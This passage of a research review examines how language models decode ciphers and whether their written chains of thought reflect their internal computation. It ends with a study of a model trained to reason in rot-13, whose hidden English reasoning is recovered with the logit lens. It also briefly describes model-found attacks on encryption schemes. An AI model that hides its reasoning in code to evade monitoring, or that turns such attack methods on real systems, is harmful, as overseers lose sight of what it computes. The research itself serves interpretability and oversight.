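The cipher and the examples in the prompt stayed the same, so the change in the text must have caused the drop. The noise made some texts longer as well as stranger, and longer texts give a model more chances to make an error. But the misspelled words in the examples are no harder to decode letter by letter than correctly spelled ones, and R1 still lost well over half of its correct answers.

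In another comparison, the models decoded lines of literature, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than private data. R1 averaged 47 percent on the literary lines and 29 percent on the private data across the nine ciphers. This is weaker evidence for a general bias towards likely text, since a model that decodes a few words of a famous line may complete the rest from memorized text.

The wrong answers also show where the models departed from the letters. Li and colleagues sorted them into types:

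- **Names.** "Ledia, an American" became "Learn, an American". Names accounted for 52 percent of Claude's errors on rot-13 and 30 percent of R1's.
- **Missing or extra characters.** These were 40 percent of R1's errors on rot-13, and could be as small as a dropped full stop.
- **Reordering.** A sentence that said Peter was born on April 23, 1985, came out as a form with the fields "Name" and "Date of Birth".
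- **Plausible substitutes.** A sergeant in the homicide department became a manager in finance.
- **Failed reasoning.** The answer had little in common with the original text.

A model that leans towards likely text is likely to get unusual names wrong, because they are unlikely strings in otherwise ordinary sentences. The reordered answers follow one of the three examples in the prompt, a form with a name, a date of birth and a passport number. The models decoded the facts about Peter correctly and then put them into that layout, which is pattern completion after a successful decoding.

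Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models had a higher share of outright failures than ordinary models, often on the easier ciphers. When a text was only written backwards, for example, some models tried needlessly complicated methods and kept revising them. o1 scored 15 percent on that cipher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 percent.

### Scores in August 2026

Later models did much better when given the rule. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran a small set of everyday tests on current models from August 17 to 31, 2026. One group of tests has ten coded words. The prompt numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and gives a formula such as f(x) = 25 - x, and the model must reply with only the decoded word. The models had no tools.

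That formula is Atbash, and it turns HOZBVW into SLAYED. Harder items use a shift that changes with the position of the letter, or a formula of the form

f(x) = (ax + b) mod 26

If *a* were 5 and *b* were 8, for example, undoing the cipher would mean subtracting 8 and then multiplying by 21, since 5 × 21 = 105 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26. Each letter takes two steps, the second of which depends on the first, and training text probably doesn't contain many worked examples for any particular pair of numbers.

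| Model | Coded words decoded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11% |

Claude Fable 5's score is probably a poor measure of its decoding ability, because Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it contained any extra text. They note that Anthropic's models frequently included their reasoning despite instructions not to. Fable 5 solved 76 percent of the logic puzzles in the same benchmark.

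The best scores are clearly better than those of GPT-4, which in 2024 made many errors even when it wrote out the formula for every letter. These scores also make it very unlikely that the models can decode only the ciphers that appeared often in their training data.

The test provides less evidence about the bias towards likely text. Some of its target words contain deliberate spelling mistakes, so a model that corrects the spelling gets the answer wrong. The high scores suggest that the best models mostly avoided this bias, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the misspelled words. The test also has only ten items, repeated on every run, and a misspelled English word is still a far more likely string than "xcbrouw".

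The ceiling effect has also returned. A model that scores 99 percent may have lost its bias, or may show it only on longer and stranger texts, as o1 did with rot-12. Token counts for each item could help distinguish these two cases, but the benchmark reports only averages over groups of tests.

*CipherBank* varied how likely the text was, and *GardenBench* tested recent models, but neither repeated the o1 study's full design, which combined common and rare shifts with likely and unlikely answers. It is therefore unclear whether the best models of 2026 still show the pattern McCoy and colleagues found in o1, where a rare shift hurts performance mainly when the answer is unlikely.

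### Breaking a cipher without the key

In most of these experiments, the model was told which shift or formula to use. Breaking an unknown cipher is a different task because the solver must find the key first.

For a shift cipher this is easy, since there are only 25 keys to try. Moving FDW back by 1 gives ECV, by 2 gives DBU and by 3 gives CAT, which is the only ordinary English word among the 25 possibilities. The solver recognizes the right key by its result. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

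P(key | coded text) is proportional to P(text that the key produces) × P(key)

A preference for likely text can therefore cause errors when the key is known, because the letters already determine the answer, but a model needs that preference to identify the answer when the key is unknown. The tendency that makes a model misread "rakibo" as "ranker" could also make it better at breaking ciphers.

When each letter can stand for any other, a 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, too many to try them all. A solver has to guess part of the key, for instance from the most common letters, and revise the guess as words begin to appear.

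To study how models learn new languages, Bafna, Shim and colleagues disguised existing ones by replacing vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants (*RASHID*, March 2026). The disguise would be useless if the model could decode it, so they tested GPT-5.1 on 150 disguised texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They told it to guess the language, then the method of coding, then decode the text and translate it into English.

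GPT-5.1 failed at nearly every stage. It often recognized Polish, but it consistently mistook French, Turkish, Hindi and Telugu for disguised English. Its decoded texts were close to random even when it had guessed the language correctly. When the prompt also supplied a glossary, the model tended to produce text that fitted the request by translating the English meanings back into the language it had guessed, instead of decoding the letters.

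Bafna and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at its default settings and gave it little coded text. They acknowledge that a model might succeed with more text, suitable training or a better setup.

### Attacks on modern encryption

Models that can write and run programs have broken encryption schemes far more complex than a letter substitution. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) contains 191 tasks, mostly drawn from schemes that cryptographers had entered in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Some of these schemes encrypt messages, while others sign documents or compute digital fingerprints of files.

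A typical task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the scheme's source code and a Linux computer on which it can write and run programs.
2. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow.
3. The model submits a program that carries out its attack.
4. The testers run that program again with new secrets, and the attack counts only if it still works.

Practical attacks on 49 of the schemes were already public. The five models tested broke between 65 percent (the open model GLM-5.2) and 86 percent (Claude Mythos 5) of these schemes, but they may have memorized some of the attacks.

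Fluri and colleagues looked for cases in which memory couldn't explain the result. One was an attack on a scheme called AIMer, which cryptographers published in May 2026, after the reported end of the training data of every model the researchers tested on it. Four of six models found a working attack in at least one version of the task. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also each independently found a way to recover the full key of a scheme called SpoC. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, which lets an attacker work back to the key from two queries. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported this attack before.

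### When a program does the decoding

Such attacks are good evidence against the claim that models can only reproduce solutions from their training text. They are much weaker evidence about what the chain of thought does, because the models could run code.

Musawi and Lu show how much running code can matter, even for a simple cipher. They asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for a shift cipher and then give the answer itself, without running the function. Its answers were no better than with other prompts. When the researchers ran the functions, every one produced the correct text, for nonsense as well as real words. With access to Python, GPT-4o would have appeared to decode every shift perfectly. Its chain of thought would have been the same, but the results would no longer have shown its errors in handling letters.

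Programs for shift ciphers are also common in training text, so a model could write one from memory and have a computer carry out the multi-step computation exactly. The correct answer would then come from both a familiar pattern and a real computation, but the computation would happen outside the model. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running Python code might overcome models' bias towards likely text, because such a program doesn't make probabilistic judgments.

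Search also makes it harder to judge a model's reasoning from its answer. A solver can try thousands of keys and have a program automatically pick out one that works. The decoded text looks the same whether the model's reasoning narrowed the search intelligently or hardly at all. Fluri and colleagues counted a scheme as broken if at least one of two attempts succeeded, which is a sensible way to measure a threat but a poor measure of how reliable the reasoning was in any one attempt.

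The records of the models' work contain some evidence about their reasoning. When a model failed, it had usually found the right weakness but couldn't turn it into a working attack in time. Often it had handed the problem to a general-purpose solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, and the solver never finished. Mythos 5 broke several of the hardest schemes by writing attacks tailored to their structure. So the models' analysis contributed something that search alone didn't.

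Finding out whether the written reasoning *produced* that analysis would require altering the chain and checking whether the attack changed. Fluri and colleagues only read the records, and they acknowledge that they can't fully tell from the records whether a model derived or remembered an attack that was already in the literature.

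## Small models trained from scratch on letter rotations

GPT-4 probably decodes rot-13 better than rot-12 because rot-13 was so common in its training text, but outsiders can't check what that text contained. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on only letter puzzles. They knew every training example, so they could test the models on puzzles that differed from those examples in one chosen respect.

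### Two operations on four letters

Each puzzle starts with a string of four letters, of which there are 26^4 = 456,976. The main experiments use two operations:

- **Rot-13** turns APPL into NCCY.
- **Cycling** moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

A question gives a string and two operations to carry out in order. For APPL with rot-13 and then cycling, the training text contains:

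1. the question: APPL, rot-13, cycle
2. the chain: NCCY, cycle
3. the answer: CCYN

The chain contains the result of the first operation and the name of the second, which the model carries out as it writes the answer. The second operation works on the string that the first produced, whereas the letters of a shift cipher are independent of one another.

The operations appear in the model's text only as labels, and the letters are tokens in no particular order, so the model has to learn from examples that A turns into N. The standard model has 4 layers and about 68,000 parameters, 500 times fewer than the transformers that learned to use dots for 3SUM.

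### A right first step and a wrong second one

The table shows how models with different training performed when asked to apply rot-13 twice. An output counts as correct only if the chain and the answer both match exactly.

| Pairs of operations in training | Correct on "rot-13, rot-13" |
|---|---|
| Rot-13 twice | 100% |
| The other three pairs | 0.01% |
| Only rot-13, then cycling | 0% |
| Only cycling twice | 0% |

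The most surprising result is in the second row, where the model had practised rot-13 as a first step and as a second step, but never as both in one question. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time, then almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that it copied the most similar path from its training, in which cycling always followed an initial rot-13. Given APPL, it would write NCCY and then cycle it to CCYN. The correct answer is APPL, because a second rot-13 undoes the first.

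The rare successes fit this explanation. Cycling and rot-13 both turn NANA into ANAN, for example. The two operations give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 strings, or 0.006 percent, which rounds to the score in the table. So the model apparently cycled every time and was right only when rot-13 would have given the same answer.

Another model produced the opposite mismatch, with all of its answers right and all of its chains wrong. Zhao and colleagues had trained it only on rot-13 followed by cycling, then asked it for the reverse order. The order doesn't affect the final string, so a model can write NCCY where the chain should have PPLA and still arrive at CCYN. Anyone who looked only at the answers would think it had learned the new order.

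These "correct chains with wrong answers" are a different failure from GPT-4 spelling one word and answering with another. GPT-4's chains contained all the letters of the answer, while these chains stop halfway through the task and the model goes wrong in the half it doesn't write down. CCYN follows from NCCY by the wrong operation, so the result doesn't show that the model ignored its chain.

Zhao and colleagues later added an operation that reverses the string, because the order of reversing and cycling affects the result. The lucky answers then disappeared. A model trained on one order got every chain and every answer wrong on the other. Models trained on three of the four pairs fully solved 7 to 9 percent of questions with the missing pair. Cycling and reversing give the same result for about 4 percent of strings, so luck explains some of these successes, but perhaps not all.

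### Other lengths, letters and formats

A model trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. When Zhao and colleagues gave one such model IGLLQ, it answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of TYYDV.

Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. One model had trained only on questions that applied rot-13 twice. When asked to apply it once to AABD, the model wrote an eight-letter chain of thought and then answered AABD instead of NNOQ. AABD would have been correct for two rotations.

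The models also failed on unfamiliar letters. One was trained on strings of letters from A to M and tested on strings from N to Z. When asked to cycle NNNQ and then apply rot-13, it wrote AACE where its chain of thought should have had NNQN. Exact matches fell to zero even when the test strings only rearranged familiar letters.

To test the effect of the prompt's format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in it at random. Changes to the letters or the operation labels did the most harm, while changes to other tokens had little effect. Insertions did more harm than deletions.

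A little extra training repaired the failures on new operations. Zhao and colleagues report that 0.015% of the new data was enough for a model to generalize quickly. If that is a percentage of all 456,976 strings, it is about 70 examples. They call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases and warn against mistaking it for true generalization.

But 70 examples can't contain the answers for the remaining 456,900 or so strings. Their 280 letters, about 11 of each, are still enough to show what rot-13 does to every letter of the alphabet. A model that learns the operation from so few strings must be applying some general rule to letters and positions, even if the rule is only a list of 26 letter pairs.

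### Could any learner have passed?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage": models reproduce chains like those in their training data, and fail when a question departs from it. That describes their models well. Whether the failures reveal anything about reasoning depends on what the models had a chance to learn, and several of the tests were impossible or close to it:

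- A model that trained only on cycling never saw the label for rot-13. A person who had seen only the same examples couldn't have known what the label meant either.
- A model that trained on a single pair saw the same two labels in every question. It could get full marks by ignoring them, because "do what the labels say" and "always rotate, then cycle" gave identical answers.
- A model that saw rot-13 applied only to the letters A to M had no evidence of what N turns into. People know that the alphabet wraps around, but these models had no alphabet.
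- If a letter is missing from the question, nobody can put it back.

The test with three pairs in training was much fairer. The model had seen both operations in both positions, and most people would have worked out the fourth pair. The rule "after rot-13, always cycle" also fitted everything the model had seen, but it's an odd rule to prefer. This result is the paper's best evidence that a model can learn to complete sequences when a more general procedure was available.

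The mathematics adds less. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + sampling term

Here B is the largest possible error on one question, and Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. In the tests on new pairs, no test question appears in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since this is twice the largest possible error, any result from perfect scores to complete failure would satisfy the bound. Under a second theorem, success falls exponentially as questions become more novel, but the proof depends on the assumption that each new feature multiplies the chance of success by a fixed fraction.

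The distance also depends on what one compares. A question can be new as a whole even if every step in it is familiar. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, start from the steps and prove that

error on the whole task ≤ constant × sum of the errors on its steps

The constant depends on the number of tokens per step, but not on the number of steps. If a model can perform each step reliably regardless of what came before, it can solve long problems of a kind it never saw in training. The three-pair model could perform rot-13 as a second step only after cycling, so it hadn't learned to perform that step regardless of what came before.

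### Bigger models and more varied practice

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Goedecke objected that we can't learn much about large models from one this small. He also argued that the puzzles involve computation and not reasoning, since a model never has to choose between approaches or notice its mistakes. His other objection was that people also do badly outside their field.

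The second point matters for the word "reasoning", but a purely computational task is still a reasonable test of whether a chain carries out a computation. The comparison with people is fair, though a person who understood both operations would probably not fail on a new pair of them. The opening example in Zhao and colleagues' paper is also dated. In it, Google's Gemini works out that 1776 was a leap year and then concludes that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved the question easily when tested.

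As for size, the current version of the paper includes models of up to 3 billion parameters that trained from scratch, and they failed in the same ways. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models, meaning that they trained them further, on the same puzzles:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
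| Partly or wholly new operations | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32% | 10% |

So the failures aren't limited to tiny models. But the large model was fine-tuned on about 3 million examples of very similar puzzles (24,000 rounds of 128). Its scores measure performance after that much practice on one template, and may be a poor guide to what it could do before.

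Liang and colleagues got very different results from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. Their puzzles apply five operations (reverse, rotate, substitute, duplicate and remove duplicates) to strings of six symbols. They trained the model on at most a few thousand examples and tested it on longer problems.

| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step problems, with chains | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
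| 3-step problems, with chains | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3- and 5-step problems, with chains | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 3-step problems, no chains | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

There are 125 possible three-step sequences of five operations and almost 2 million nine-step ones, so the model can't have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of the problems it solved. It needed written steps to solve them. Accuracy still fell faster than noisy reasoning with a constant error rate would predict. At such a rate, the model's unrounded score of 99.3 percent at three steps would fall to 98 percent at nine, but it scored 79 percent. Distance from training therefore still lowers accuracy, but gradually.

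In the same study, Liang and colleagues ran a test much like the three-pair test. They left one operation out of all multi-step training problems, so the model practised it only on its own. When they left out reversal, the model solved 87 percent of nine-step problems with chains of thought and 6 percent without. When they left out duplication, it solved 67 percent with them and 3 percent without.

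Accuracy also depended on what the chain contained. Normally each line gives the current string and the operations that remain. When the researchers removed this record from the training chains, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85 to 68 percent. We would expect this drop if the model reads its current state from the chain and uses it for the next step.

Qwen3-4B generalized and Qwen3-14B didn't, most likely because Qwen3-4B was trained on a greater variety of operations. Two operations form only four pairs, and a model can learn each pair as a fixed routine. Training on five operations in changing orders makes it easier to learn the operations themselves. Size can't explain the result, since the smaller model did better. But the two studies also used different puzzles and amounts of fine-tuning, so it isn't certain that variety was the reason.

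### Learning the steps from correct answers alone

These models learned by imitating chains written for them, whereas reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved what training with such rewards does in one simple case.

The task has two separate lines of points joined by arrows, such as A → B → C → D and P → Q → R → S. The model receives the six arrows in any order and a starting point, say B, and has to name the end of that line, D. It writes one point after another until it reaches D or S. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct end and 0 otherwise, regardless of the points it wrote before that.

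A transformer of fixed depth can't always give the answer at once, under the same unproved assumption as in the five-cups problem. With written steps, the model can earn the reward either by following the arrows or by wandering back and forth along the correct line until it happens to reach the end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about which method the model learns:

- Suppose a fixed share of training questions start within a few steps of the end. The model then learns to follow the arrows, with a chance of error per step as small as one likes. The training time needed grows with the square of the length of the line. The method works from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training.
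- Suppose every training question starts far from the end, at a distance that grows with the length of the line. The model's behaviour then hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with that length.

The reason lies in how much a reward tells the model. Early in training it sometimes jumps to an unrelated point instead of moving to a neighbour. If *h* is the chance that it makes such a jump at least once, then

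P(right end) = (1 - h) × P(right end without a jump) + h × 1/2

After a jump, both ends are equally likely. Suppose each step has a 10 percent chance of a jump. A two-step attempt avoids jumps 81 percent of the time, so a reward is good evidence that the steps were right. A 50-step attempt avoids them only 0.5 percent of the time, so its result is almost random and the model learns almost nothing from a reward. The model learns to follow an arrow from short questions, and it can then repeat that step to solve long ones.

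The proof covers a transformer with a single layer and a simplified form of attention. It also assumes that the model starts with a slight bias toward moving forward, which training then strengthens. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the other simplifications and got the same behaviour.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations, rewarding correct final answers in the required format. All the test problems had difficulty 15 on their scale.

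| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better on the hardest problems when its training excluded them than when it trained only on them. The researchers also had a language model label 100 correct solutions from a version where each value depended on just one other. According to those labels, the trained model had traced the equations back from the unknown and then calculated forward in 98 of them.

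This contradicts the broad conclusion that chains of thought can only reproduce patterns from training, but not the experiments behind it. Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on questions with two operations, so nothing in the training favoured a procedure that could stop sooner or go on longer. When they added questions with a different number of operations to the training data, accuracy on those questions rose.

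Other studies disagree about how much reinforcement learning helps when a problem combines several skills. In *OMEGA (2025)*, models trained this way often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills but almost always failed when a problem required two of them. *Select and Improve (2026)* reports that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without those examples it gained nothing, even though it had all the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

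Results on tasks closer to the letter puzzles are more favourable. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules (2026)* found that, on nested string operations, rewards for the final string substantially improved accuracy at different depths of nesting. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models later solved games with more numbers and games whose solutions had a new structure, though some structures stayed difficult.

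### Computing one answer and recalling another

A memorized answer doesn't rule out computation either, because a model can memorize and compute at once. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. The training data might list 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. No rule leads to 7143, so the transformer can only memorize it.

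The transformer first learned to add. After about 4,000 training steps it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It learned the wrong answers only later. By the end it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer from each of the four layers. On the mislabelled sums, the third layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about a tenth of the time. The last layer gave the correct digit close to 0 percent of the time and the memorized one close to 100 percent, so the transformer was still working out the sum and then replacing the result with the memorized answer.

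A second task shows that recalling a memorized answer can depend on the computation. The question "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" takes two steps: Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. When the training data gave a wrong name as the answer, removing the information about Drew from a transformer's activations made it considerably worse at recalling that name, even though it could have memorized the name without identifying Drew. The removal reduced its accuracy on new questions even more.

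In the addition task, they traced the memorized answers to small changes in individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028 = 7564, its activation dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 after the transformer memorized the false answer 6108. Its response to other sums stayed much the same.

These transformers answered without writing any steps, so the experiment concerns hidden computation, not chains of thought. It does make a wrong answer to a letter puzzle weaker evidence that the model never computed the right one. A model that answers CCYN where APPL is correct has produced a familiar pattern, but its output alone doesn't show whether it also computed APPL in an earlier layer.

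## English words found inside a model that writes in rot-13

The transformers that memorized wrong sums had often computed the right ones in an earlier layer, so a model's output can differ from what its activations contain. Researchers can look for a similar difference during reasoning when a chain of thought is written in a cipher. In the experiments so far, the cipher was the problem to solve. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) instead used a model that read a question in English, reasoned about it in rot-13 and answered in English.

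If the model computes with the symbols it writes, its activations should also contain rot-13. If they contain something else, the computation takes a different form from the written chain of thought, even when every line of the chain is correct.

### Two steps in code

Fang and Marks fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, to write its chain of thought in rot-13. They then gave it 50 questions that each take two steps before the answer. One asks for the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento, which appear in the chain as Fnyyl Evqr, Pnyvsbeavn and Fnpenzragb.

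Fang and Marks scored the chains by translating them back into English and searching for the names, allowing for typos. The model named the right person in 73.5 percent of cases and the right state in 83.7 percent. Its final answer was right 72 percent of the time.

These scores measure the written text, not the activations, and they are a little rough. The two percentages for the steps match 36 and 41 out of 49, the number of questions in the printed list. The answer key also wrongly gives Oregon as the birthplace of the novelist Ken Kesey, who was born in Colorado, and New York as that of the doctor Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England. So a chain with the right birthplace could count as a failure.

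Still, the model could clearly work through most of these questions in rot-13. The steps also depend on one another, unlike the letters of a shift cipher. Anyone who doesn't know who the person is can only guess the state.

### How the logit lens works

To compare the chain with the activations, Fang and Marks used the logit lens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It works as follows:

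1. Run the model on a text and pick one token. The activations for that token at each layer form a list, which has 1,600 numbers in the version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist examined.
2. Normally, the model turns only the last layer's list into words. It multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score.
3. Take the list from an earlier layer and apply the same table to it.
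4. Convert the scores into probabilities and see which token comes out on top.

If *h* is the list at some layer and *w* is a token's row in the table, then

score(token) = w · norm(h)

P(token) = e^score(token) / sum of e^score over all tokens

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model always applies before its output.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "California" with the row (1, 0) and its rot-13 form "Pnyvsbeavn" with the row (0, 1). If a middle layer's list is (3, 1) after rescaling, the scores are 3 and 1, and the lens gives "California" a probability of 88 percent. If the last layer's list is (1, 4), "Pnyvsbeavn" gets 95 percent and the model writes it, so the English word appears in the lens's results but not in the text.

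Training fits the table to the last layer, so it isn't guaranteed to work on a middle one. It often does because each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. For example, when GPT-2 read "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") in earlier layers, before the model reached the correct "oregressive".

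But nostalgebraist also pointed out that a model could do exactly the same computation while rearranging its numbers at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. The lens's output is often nonsense in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows a passage on which the logit lens found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo before layer 21, while a lens with a trained correction for each layer found interpretable predictions earlier. A failed reading therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

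### California before Pnyvsbeavn

For each word in the coded chains, Fang and Marks measured the probability that the lens gave to its English translation as the model wrote the word. This probability peaked in the middle-to-late layers, around layer 58 of 80. The last layer has to favour rot-13, because that is what the model writes.

Putting the lens's top words in order gives a rough English version of the chain. For the astronaut question, the readings at layer 58 include "Ride born California whose capital". Fang and Marks used a small language model to turn such fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one to grade how closely the paragraphs matched the decoded chain. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and dropping the readings with low scores improved the match further.

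The raw readings are better evidence than the grades, which partly measure how well the small model guesses. For example, the small model wrote that Ride was born in Sacramento, a claim that appears nowhere in the chain.

One example suggests that the lens finds more than a translation of the text. When Fang and Marks asked about the US secretary of state in 2009, the chain named Hillary Clinton. Before that name, the lens repeatedly gave "Cond", apparently from Condoleezza Rice, whom the chain never mentions. Rice held the office until January 20 of that year, so she was a plausible answer. The model may have considered Rice internally before writing Clinton, though one example can't establish this.

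So the model represents at least some of its intermediate results in a different form from the text. It represents California in a form that the lens decodes as English, and only the later layers convert this into coded letters. Fang and Marks got a similar result with probes, which are simple detectors. They built the probes from the English names, and the probes also responded when the coded chain reached the same person or state.

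The English words found inside the model make one version of pattern completion unlikely, in which the model has only learned which coded strings tend to follow others. The model connects the coded strings to the words they stand for. But the readings don't show how it gets from Ride to California. It could be completing a familiar sentence, "Sally Ride was born in California", from memory and then encoding the result.

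The readings also don't show how much the model relies on the coded letters after writing them. It might decode "Pnyvsbeavn" and use the result to find the capital. Or, when it writes later tokens, it might get California directly from the activations at the earlier ones, in which case the coded word would matter much less.

### English or something close to it

Models show a similar pattern when they write in other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 to translate French words such as *fleur* into Chinese. The answer is 花, but the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers. In the 80-layer version, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten. Fang and Marks's peak at layer 58 falls within the English range, although their model is a later Llama.

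The effect varies with the kind of word and the model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words like "the" and "of" mostly didn't in two of their four models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English word appeared in the middle layers for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 and 41 percent in Aya 23, which was trained on the widest range of languages.

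Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, because English made up about 90 percent of its training text. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model thinks in English and then translates, since most of what the middle layers contained had little to do with choosing the next token.

This caution applies even more to rot-13. The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, which includes whole tokens for common English words but only fragments of most coded words. A language-neutral representation of California would probably still come out as "California".

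*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related problem with lenses fitted to sample texts. From the same activations in Qwen3.5-9B, a lens fitted on English text produced "London" and one fitted on Chinese text produced "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. Fang and Marks used the plain logit lens, which involves no such fitting, so this bias can't explain their result. But the example shows that a lens's output can be in a different language from the model's computation.

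In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated language from content by changing a model's activations. They took sentences that the model translated well in one language pair and badly in another, and copied the activations at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying layer 16 from a run with English output switched most outputs to English, and a run on an unrelated sentence worked as well as one on the same sentence. Using the same sentence helped only from layer 17 onward. The final language was settled around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

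In these models, a general signal for English comes before the content, which doesn't fit the simple picture that later layers translate a finished English sentence. Whether the rot-13 model works in this order is unknown. The finding that its internal results differ in form from its text holds in either case, because it doesn't require those results to be in English.

### Words that are present but unused

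Fang and Marks read the activations without changing them, so they didn't show that the word "California" causes the model to answer "Sacramento".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models with a refined lens that estimates how activations at each layer affect the words a model goes on to write. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

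Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps also worked across languages. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese for "big", but replacing the English "big" with "long" in its activations made it write the Chinese for "long".

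In other cases the word was present but the model didn't use it. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in every task. When Claude was asked about a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when Claude only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

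The rot-13 model may or may not use a readable "California" to reach its answer. One test would be to replace it with "Texas" around layer 58 and see whether the chain continues to "Nhfgva", which is "Austin" in rot-13. Claude's results on other two-step questions make it plausible that the swap would often work. But Claude had to answer without writing out any steps, while the rot-13 model can also look back at its coded text.

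Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest words readable in Sonnet 4.5's activations at each token, except those it was about to write. Sonnet then did much worse at decoding shift ciphers than the smaller Haiku 4.5 normally does, but its performance barely changed on tasks like judging whether a text is positive or negative. On school mathematics problems, the suppression did much less harm when Sonnet wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. They suggest that writing the steps lets the model keep less in its activations. If the same is true in rot-13, the coded words may carry part of the computation even though they look nothing like the English words in the activations.

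### How far the result extends

The form of the internal results may depend heavily on how the model learned to write in code. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their light training could have left the original model's English processing largely in place and added only an encoding step near the output. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they compared small models that had learned unusual behaviours in different ways, and found that the training strongly affected how well the logit lens and similar methods worked. Models that learned the behaviour in an added round of training were often easier to interpret than those that learned it through a more realistic process.

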